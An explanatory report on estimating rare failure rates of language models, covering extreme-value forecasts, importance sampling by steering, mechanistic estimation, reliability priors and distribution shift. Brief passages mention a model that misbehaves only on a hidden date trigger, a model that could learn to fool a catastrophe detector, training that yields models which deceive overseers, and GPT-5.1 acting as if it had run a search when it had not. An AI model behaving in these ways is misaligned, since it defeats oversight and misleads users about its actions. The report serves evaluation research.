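*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing 200 tests for DistilBERT, a small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. On a set of 3,000 reviews, random sampling found about 20 failures, while a stratified design guided by the model's confidence found about 79.

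A design that is good at finding failures can be poor at measuring how common they are. Without correction, 79 failures in 200 tests would suggest a failure rate of 40%, when the true rate was 10%. Weighting could correct this bias because the tests came from known groups, but this design still generally estimated accuracy less well than random sampling did.

There are usually no weights to apply to adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke failures. Suppose 50 of 500 such prompts cause failures. If similar requests make up one in 10,000 of the company's real requests and cause failures equally often, they add 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If they make up one in 100, they add 0.1 points. The test can't show how common such requests are, and it provides no evidence about ordinary requests. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on its deliberately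 difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

Choosing a sample because it looks representative also gives up the usual guarantee. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well an AI judge's scores track human scores. It draws 20 random subsets and has people score the one where the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them across the full dataset. This needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for similar accuracy. But the estimate is no longer unbiased, and its accuracy depends on human scores following the same pattern as the AI scores.

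The company can still use adversarial testing to decide where to take a random sample. If testers find a wrong dose for an infants' medicine, the company can search its real traffic for questions about that medicine and have experts check randomly chosen answers. If the experts check 299 answers and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those questions is 1%. If such questions make up one request in a thousand, their failures could then add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

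## How can failures too rare for the sample be estimated?

If the company checks 3,000 answers, the sample will almost certainly contain no failures, whether the model fails once in a million answers or once in a billion. The company would need about three million random checks to tell the two rates apart, at a cost of $150 million.

Researchers have tried three ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from far fewer samples. They extend a trend from the riskiest requests in a small test, draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, or calculate the rate from the model's internal workings. Each method replaces most of the checks with an assumption, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.

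### Extending the trend from the riskiest requests

A test of 1,000 requests may produce no failures and still show that some requests came much closer to failure than others. Jones and colleagues measure each request's elicitation probability, *p* (the chance that a single answer to it is a failure), and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of requests.

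They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If *S* is the share of requests that score above ψ, then

ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* requests, the riskiest should score at about the level that only one request in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

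ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of *p* shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend continues, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000. So even if no request in a test of 1,000 fails more than once in 10,000 tries, the riskiest in 100,000 would be expected to fail about once in 60.

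To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used small sets of these requests to forecast the highest risk in larger sets. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all set sizes and the four models tested, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

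Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these tests used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which researchers can calculate without generating any text. Because real harmful answers vary in wording, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability that any request would produce such an answer were off by 17 percentage points on average.

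The method assumes that the trend in the ten highest scores continues far beyond the test. With only ten points, an unusual test set can change the slope of the fitted line. The trend also can't reveal a failure with a separate cause. For instance, Hilton describes a model that misbehaves only when it detects that the year is 2032, which could produce ordinary scores on every request before then.

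The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. To forecast a year's traffic of 365 million requests from a test of 1,000, the company would have to extend the line by more than five orders of magnitude. It would also have to assume that the mix of requests stayed the same, which a later section examines.

### Sampling the same request thousands of times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models trained to be safe on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, comparing a single try at each request with 10,000 tries at each. For the single try, the model always chose the most likely next word. For the 10,000 tries, it chose words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do.

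| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one try | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A single try per request would have suggested that the model was safe on nearly all of them and no riskier than Qwen2.5-7B.

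Measuring rates this way takes 3.13 million answers per model, which would cost the company about $157 million if its experts read them all. Even an AI judge would be slow and expensive at that scale.

### Drawing answers from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks* alters the model by steering. The researchers record the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, calculate the average difference between the two, and add a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it writes. This makes harmful answers more likely.

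For a given request, the estimate is

failure rate = (1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the *k* sampled answers

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge marks answer *x* as harmful and 0 if not, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model would. The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) works like the weights in active sampling. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

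Suppose the original model fails on a particular request once in 10,000 answers and the altered model fails once in ten. In 500 answers from the altered model, the judge would find about 50 failures. If each had a weight of 0.001, the estimated failure rate for the original model would be 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that rate. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing any failure, and it would take about 560,000 to reach the same 13% standard error.

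Real savings are smaller because the weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate less precise. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The researchers also tried it on flattery and invented facts, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

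The method assumes that the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can, meaning *q*(*x*) must be above zero wherever *p*(*x*) is. The researchers can guarantee this by blending the two models' probabilities for each word, or by switching back to the original model after the first part of the answer.

But a probability just above zero isn't much help in a small sample. Suppose steering makes half of the original model's failures much more common and leaves the other half as rare as before. A sample of 500 would probably contain none of the failures that stayed rare, so the estimate would be about half the true rate, with no sign of the error in the sample.

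The lowest estimates are also hard to verify. The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which 10,000 answers contained no failures. One of the paper's estimates for Phi-4 is five failures in a trillion, far below any rate that 10,000 answers could confirm.

When another AI model reworded that request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, the riskiest version had an estimated failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request went from zero to 14%. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

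The researchers dealt with this by combining importance sampling with extreme value theory. They estimated failure rates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the chance that the worst of the remaining requests would exceed a given rate. The predictions were close, but the test may have been easy. If the researchers assigned each rewording at random, nearly every remaining request was a variant of one they had already measured.

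To use steering, the company would need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have that access. The experiments also covered only single questions and models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

### Estimating the rate from the model's internals

Extrapolation and importance sampling both rely on observed answers. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the organisation's researchers, argues against ever assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. Training adjusts a model to look good to people, and may produce one that fools them. The account objects less to sampling users' requests, since nothing has adjusted those to look safe.

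The rule of three is still valid despite this argument. If the company draws answers at random from real traffic and the experts can recognise the failures, the bound holds for that traffic even if the model is deceptive. The argument applies to failure rates too low for the sample to bound, and to requests outside the sampled mix.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowledge of a model's structure could help estimate rare failures. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each met by one output in a million. If the model's structure can be used to show that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million samples, while observing the combination would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occur together, the true rate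 is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of neural network, there is a method that uses an explanation of the network's structure and is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. The organisation hopes that such a method would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

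*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turns the problem into a measurable task called low-probability estimation. Given a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, a method must estimate how often the property occurs. The paper tests a harmless and very simple property, whether the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token.

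The researchers tested language models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of random text. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model to find the true probability of each output token, then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

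Two methods used importance sampling, but altered the inputs instead of the model. They searched for text that made the target more likely and weighted each result to correct for the search. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 observations into about four billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

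Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study a model's internals, because importance sampling works only if a search can find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

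Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of methods depends on how the test scores mistakes. Partly because their scoring formula couldn't handle an estimate of zero, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high.

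Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a billion, it could use nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It starts with many examples of the model's internal activity and keeps those closest to producing the rare event. It then copies and varies the survivors and repeats the process. Multiplying together the shares that survive each step gives the estimate.

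When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the other. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. That makes it the more cautious choice for safety, though overestimating on one benchmark doesn't guarantee an upper bound elsewhere. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the new method's worst underestimates to its own assumption about how internal activity varies.

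### Estimating without running the model

The organisation's most recent results come from a method that does not run the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random, untrained weights. Their method starts from the known bell-shaped distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change the averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve.

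In one test, the new method estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below one in 5,695. The new method's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, or around two in a million. It beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

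That network had four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method estimated average outputs less accurately than ordinary sampling, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again on a wide enough network. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports related methods that are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, but those problems are also random.

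This method is much harder to apply to trained networks. It tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complex departures much more important. The method would need a way to identify which ones matter. The organisation hopes to record them as training creates them, but it hasn't yet shown how.

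Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he notes that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve simple mathematics problems. The company therefore can't use this approach to certify a modern language model.

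### Automatic scorers

The methods above need a way to decide which outputs count as failures, and in practice this is an automatic scorer. Jones and colleagues used a fixed answer or a keyword, and *Estimating Tail Risks* used AI judges. Wu and Hilton studied single-token outputs, which needed no judgement, but for a realistic failure such as writing buggy code, they suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and counting a yes as a failure. *Competing with sampling* proposes a "catastrophe detector" made of AI models and warns that a smarter model could learn to fool it.

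The scorer's errors limit how low a failure rate these methods can measure because, as with any AI judge, false alarms outnumber real failures when failures are rare enough. Importance sampling doesn't help, because its weights return both false alarms and failures to their original frequencies.

Repeated sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only harmless answers would be flagged at least once after 10,000 tries. The results in the table are probably not mostly false alarms, since the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, they affected at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The judge could still be less reliable on another model's answers.

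The company's experts could remove most false alarms by reviewing the flagged answers. In the importance-sampling example, the judge flagged about 50 answers, which would cost $2,500 to review. The company could afford that for a few important requests, but reviewing the flagged answers for all 313 would cost about $780,000.

Missed failures are harder to correct for. Even if people checked 3,000 of the original model's unflagged answers and found no failures, the failure rate among unflagged answers could still be 0.1%, ten times the rate in the example. Checking unflagged answers from the altered model would give a tighter bound only for the kinds of failure that steering makes more common, and the researchers build the steering from examples already labelled as harmful.

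## Can testing alone show very high reliability?

Engineers faced this question long before language models existed, because some software can kill people when it fails. A limit often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

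In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long a test for such rates would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is weak evidence, so they also designed a test with a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. That test has to run until the third failure, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives the same total, 30 billion hours, for a test with no failures.

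Some software avoids this problem because testers can run it much faster than real time. If a system received one input a month in use, and testers could try ten a second, testing would take 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. A language model can also produce test answers quickly, but somebody has to decide whether each one is right. Butler and Finelli warn that judging the output often takes longer than running the software. The company's experts would still need half an hour per answer.

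### The odds after a long clean run

Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours. They assume that failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, that the test conditions match real use, and that every value of λ was equally plausible beforehand. A program with rate λ survives the test with probability exp(−λ*t*₀), so after a clean run the probability density of λ is *t*₀exp(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over that density gives

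P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance of running another *t* hours without failure is one half. A thousand failure-free hours of testing give a 50% chance of another thousand and a 9% chance of another ten thousand. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, a system would first have to run for a billion hours in testing without failure.

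By the same reasoning, if the company checks 3,000 answers and all are acceptable, a uniform prior gives even odds that the next 3,000 will all be acceptable too, and a 0.3% chance that a full day's million answers will be.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat prior is unrealistic. It treats a rate between one and two failures an hour as just as likely as a rate between zero and one, which is pessimistic for any carefully built program. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, favours lower rates. After a test without failures, it raises the chance of an equally long run without failure from 50% to 71%. But even with this prior, a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure requires about 333 million hours of failure-free testing, so the choice between vague priors hardly matters here.

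A strong prior can support a claim of very high reliability, but then the test adds little. In one of their examples, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. When one command-and-control system was tested, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a new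 failure-free run after each repair.

The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote described good engineering practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show that a program met such a target. British nuclear industry guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looked.

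### Driverless cars

Cars have an easier target, because human drivers kill people far more often than airliner software does. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this at 95% confidence. According to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so test-driving alone couldn't provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

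Ten years later, the volume of driving has nearly reached that level. By June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that this was an 82% reduction. Together, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

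With that many crashes, chance is a minor source of error. If the human figure is right, the 95% margin of error puts the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The larger uncertainty is whether Waymo chose a fair comparison. An independent study, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), supports the general result. It gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The two analyses may not count the same kinds of crash, so their percentages need not match.

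The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the 2013 rate human drivers would have had only about three in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had no deaths over that distance, the record would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. With one death, showing this would take about 435 million miles. A fleet that had cut deaths by 82% would have a 59% chance of having none in 271 million miles, and a fleet that had halved them would have a 23% chance, so a record with no deaths would be only weak evidence for the larger reduction over the smaller one.

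Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That makes a fall in deaths likely, but this is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones. The 2013 benchmark is also a national average that includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo mostly drives in cities. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on city streets, Waymo needs more miles to show that it matches them.

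Waymo reached this distance by running a taxi service, which exposed the public to the risk while the evidence accumulated. The company in the running example also serves the public and produces a million answers a day, but that volume gives it much less evidence. People usually find out about an injury crash without an expert reviewing every mile, whereas a wrong drug dose can harm somebody without anyone tracing the harm back to the answer. The company therefore learns about its failure rate mainly from the answers its experts read.

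### Giving credit for other evidence

The driving-miles calculation uses only a car's record on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop a car without precautions that gave some confidence beforehand. Bayesian statistics can include that confidence as a prior. But a full prior specifies the probability of every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. Any details invented to fill the gap can make the result look better than it should.

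Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only the part of the prior that somebody can defend. Many full priors are consistent with that part, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced it for safety-critical software.

Suppose the company is 90% confident, before any checks, that its service has no fault that lets through overdoses of a particular medicine. If the fault is absent, the failure rate is zero. If it is present, the company has no idea how often it strikes, so the method puts the remaining 10% on whichever rate *z* does the most damage. After *n* clean checks, the expected failure rate is

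0.1*z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *z*)ⁿ)

The expected failure rate after a clean test is low if *z* is high, because a service that failed often would almost certainly not have passed, and also if *z* is very low, because failures would be so rare. For 3,000 clean checks, the *z* that gives the highest expected failure rate is about 0.035%, or one answer in 2,900. A service with that failure rate has a 35% chance of passing, so a pass lowers the probability that the fault is present from 10% to 3.8%. The expected failure rate is then 3.8% of 0.035%, or about 0.0013%. A simpler formula, 0.1/(0.9 × 2.718 × *n*), gives a slightly higher upper limit of 0.0014%.

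With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after the same checks is 1/(*n* + 2), or 0.033%, about 25 times as high. The company would need roughly 76,000 clean checks to reduce it to 0.0013%. The 90% prior therefore replaces about 73,000 checks, which would cost $3.7 million, so the company needs very good reasons for it.

| Prior confidence that the fault is absent | Highest expected failure rate after 3,000 clean checks | Expected failures per million answers |
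|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037% | 367 |
| 50% | 0.0093% | 93 |
| 90% | 0.0013% | 13 |
| 99% | 0.00012% | 1.2 |

At 10% confidence the method gives a worse figure than the uniform prior does. The same happens with cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, started from a belief that a driverless car was 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% confidence in that belief, 69 million miles without a death were enough to show that the car was at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% confidence, 476 million miles were needed, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A death can also remove the advantage of a strong prior. For a stricter limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a record with one death required 3.9 billion miles even with the 90% prior, more than three times as many as with a uniform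 prior.

The expected rate of thirteen failures per million answers can give a misleading picture of a typical day, because it averages a 96% chance of no failures and a 4% chance of about 350 a day.

A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the company wants to know the chance that tomorrow's million answers will contain no such overdose, the most damaging failure rate is about six in a million. That is low enough that 3,000 checks would almost always find no failure, but high enough to cause one on nearly any day. The guaranteed chance of a day without an overdose is then about 90.2%, barely above the 90% that the company started with.

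All these figures also assume that the checks are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that ignoring doubts about independence can make a Bayesian result extremely optimistic.

### What could justify 90% confidence?

The prior has to be a belief that the fault is absent, not just rare. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.05%. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts all of the 99% at exactly 0.05%, so no number of clean checks can lower the expected rate below that figure. They think engineers can more plausibly defend a belief that a system has no faults, at least if it has a simple function and design and some formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

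Nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that a language model never makes a mistake of any kind. The company might be able to justify that confidence in a short conventional program that blocks any answer giving more than a fixed maximum dose of one medicine, because engineers could inspect every line of it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in driverless cars could similarly come from a simple safety system, separate from the neural networks, that can stop the car.

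A developer's track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next attempt will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The developer would need eight earlier products without the fault to reach 90%. Those products would all have to be similar to the new one, and the developer would have to know that each was free of the fault, which is hard to show by testing.

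With strong prior evidence, a modest test can support a much longer period of use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults. After *n* failure-free hours, they can expect another 10*n* without failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior, the chance of that is only 9%. An aircraft maker might therefore test for 10,000 hours to support the 100,000 hours that a small first fleet will fly in a year, then use that year's record to justify the next year's flying. Early passengers fly with less assurance than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the evidence is adequate for the flying done at each stage.

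### Neural networks and safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby also raise the main objection to using this method for AI. Confidence that conventional software has no faults comes from understanding almost completely how it works. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can inspect the result in the same way, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that nobody has solved the problem of justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars. Without such a prior, the company must rely on the figures for testing alone.

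They propose relying less on the network. Engineers put simpler systems around it to catch its failures. The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose, then rests mainly on those guards. The designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor did something similar in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts couldn't agree that the reactor's protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, regulators could accept a software failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, which later testing supported.

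A guard could greatly reduce the checking the company needs. Three thousand clean checks of the model's own answers would show that at most 0.1% of them are overdoses. If the company then planted 3,000 overdoses and the guard blocked them all, that would show that the guard misses at most 0.1% of overdoses like those. Together, the two results would show, with at least 90% confidence, that at most one answer in a million is an overdose that reaches users. Showing this by checking the finished service alone would take about 2.3 million clean checks and cost $115 million. The planted answers need little expert time because the company already knows they are overdoses.

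The calculation fails if the planted overdoses differ from the real ones. Suppose the planted ones are all in milligrams, while the model's real ones are in teaspoons, which the guard can't read. The guard would then pass its test and block none of the real overdoses. Butler and Finelli describe the same danger with backup programs. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment they cite, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version.

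Many harms are also too complicated for a simple guard to detect. A driverless car needs AI to recognise the other vehicles on the road, and no short program can recognise every dangerous piece of medical advice. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI and propose surrounding those with simpler guards.

Other safety cases make a claim about the model itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that a model cannot give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a fragment with seven components, all of which must hold, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect that to be very hard to achieve, especially for predictions about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. Several independent arguments for the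 same claim might help, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

They also propose having a panel of language models estimate the probability of each component, so that other people can reproduce the estimates. But a panel can give the same wrong estimate every time, and small errors compound across components. If each of the seven components had a true probability of 90% instead of 99.3%, confidence in the whole fragment would fall from 95% to 48%.

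## When does a checked sample stop describing the deployed model?

Every bound so far assumes that the checked answers resemble the ones users will get. For that to hold, the mix of requests, the model and its behaviour must be the same in deployment as they were in the checks. If any of these changes afterwards, the company can still calculate a bound of 0.1% from its 3,000 clean answers, but that bound applies only to the service as it was when the answers were checked.

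### When the requests change

The company can limit the damage if it knows how far the mix has moved. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of requests of kind *x* in the sampled mix, *q*(*x*) their share in deployment, and *h*(*x*) the model's failure rate on them. If no kind is more than *B* times as common in deployment as in the sampled mix, then *q*(*x*) ≤ *B* × *p*(*x*) for every kind, and so

deployed failure rate = Σ *q*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ *B* × Σ *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) = *B* × sampled failure rate

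Suppose a chain of children's clinics adopts the service, and questions about the infants' medicine rise from one request in a thousand to one in a hundred. Every other kind of request becomes slightly rarer, so *B* is 10 and the 0.1% bound loosens to 1%. The true failure rate could be that high, because all the failures might be on those questions.

Restoring the 0.1% bound with a larger sample of the old mix would take about 30,000 clean checks and cost $1.5 million. Checking the questions that became more common costs much less. If experts read 299 randomly chosen answers about the medicine and find no failures, those questions add at most 0.01 percentage points to the new failure rate. The old sample still limits the failure rate on other requests to about 0.1%. For $15,000, the company can therefore state a bound of 0.11% with at least 90% confidence.

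The inequality holds only if the failure rate within each kind of request stays the same. If questions about the medicine used to come from nurses and now come from parents, who leave out the child's weight, the model could fail more often even though the share of such questions hasn't changed.

Changes in ordinary chat requests may affect misbehaviour rates only modestly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on requests from its own period of use and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, switching between the two sets changed the measured rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Allowing for a rise of that size while still claiming a rate below 0.1% would take about 7,500 clean checks, costing $374,000. The researchers warn against assuming the same stability when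 a model gains major new abilities.

Users who search for failures make *B* unbounded. Suppose that when the company drew its sample, one request in a billion used a wording that gets the model to explain how to make a poison. Somebody then posts the wording online, and one request in a thousand uses it. *B* is now a million, and a million times 0.1% is far above 100%, so the bound is useless. If nobody had used the wording before, *B* would be infinite, and no sample of the old traffic could give a useful bound. An average over traffic can't support a claim that the model is protected against such users, because that claim is about the worst case.

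### When the model changes

An update invalidates earlier checks if it can change the model's answers. New weights, new standing instructions and a new search tool can all do this.

Some evidence carries over if the company compares the two versions on the same requests. Suppose the service always gives the same answer to the same request, and an update leaves 98% of answers unchanged, word for word. Any failure among the unchanged answers was already a failure before the update, so by the old bound such failures make up at most 0.1% of all answers. Only the other 2% need new checks. If experts read 299 of them and find no failures, failures among the changed answers add at most 0.02 percentage points. The new bound is 0.12%, with at least 90% confidence, and it costs $15,000 instead of $150,000.

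This works for a narrow fix. A newly trained model words nearly every answer differently, so almost nothing is unchanged.

The old model's failure rates are a fair forecast of the new model's, but they don't bound them. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 11 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An update can also introduce a failure that nobody has seen, and no number of checks on the previous model's answers could have bounded its rate. For example, GPT-5.1 started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking.

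The company still has its written definition of a failure, and its tests of any separate guard program remain valid as long as the new model's overdoses resemble the planted ones.

### When the checkers age

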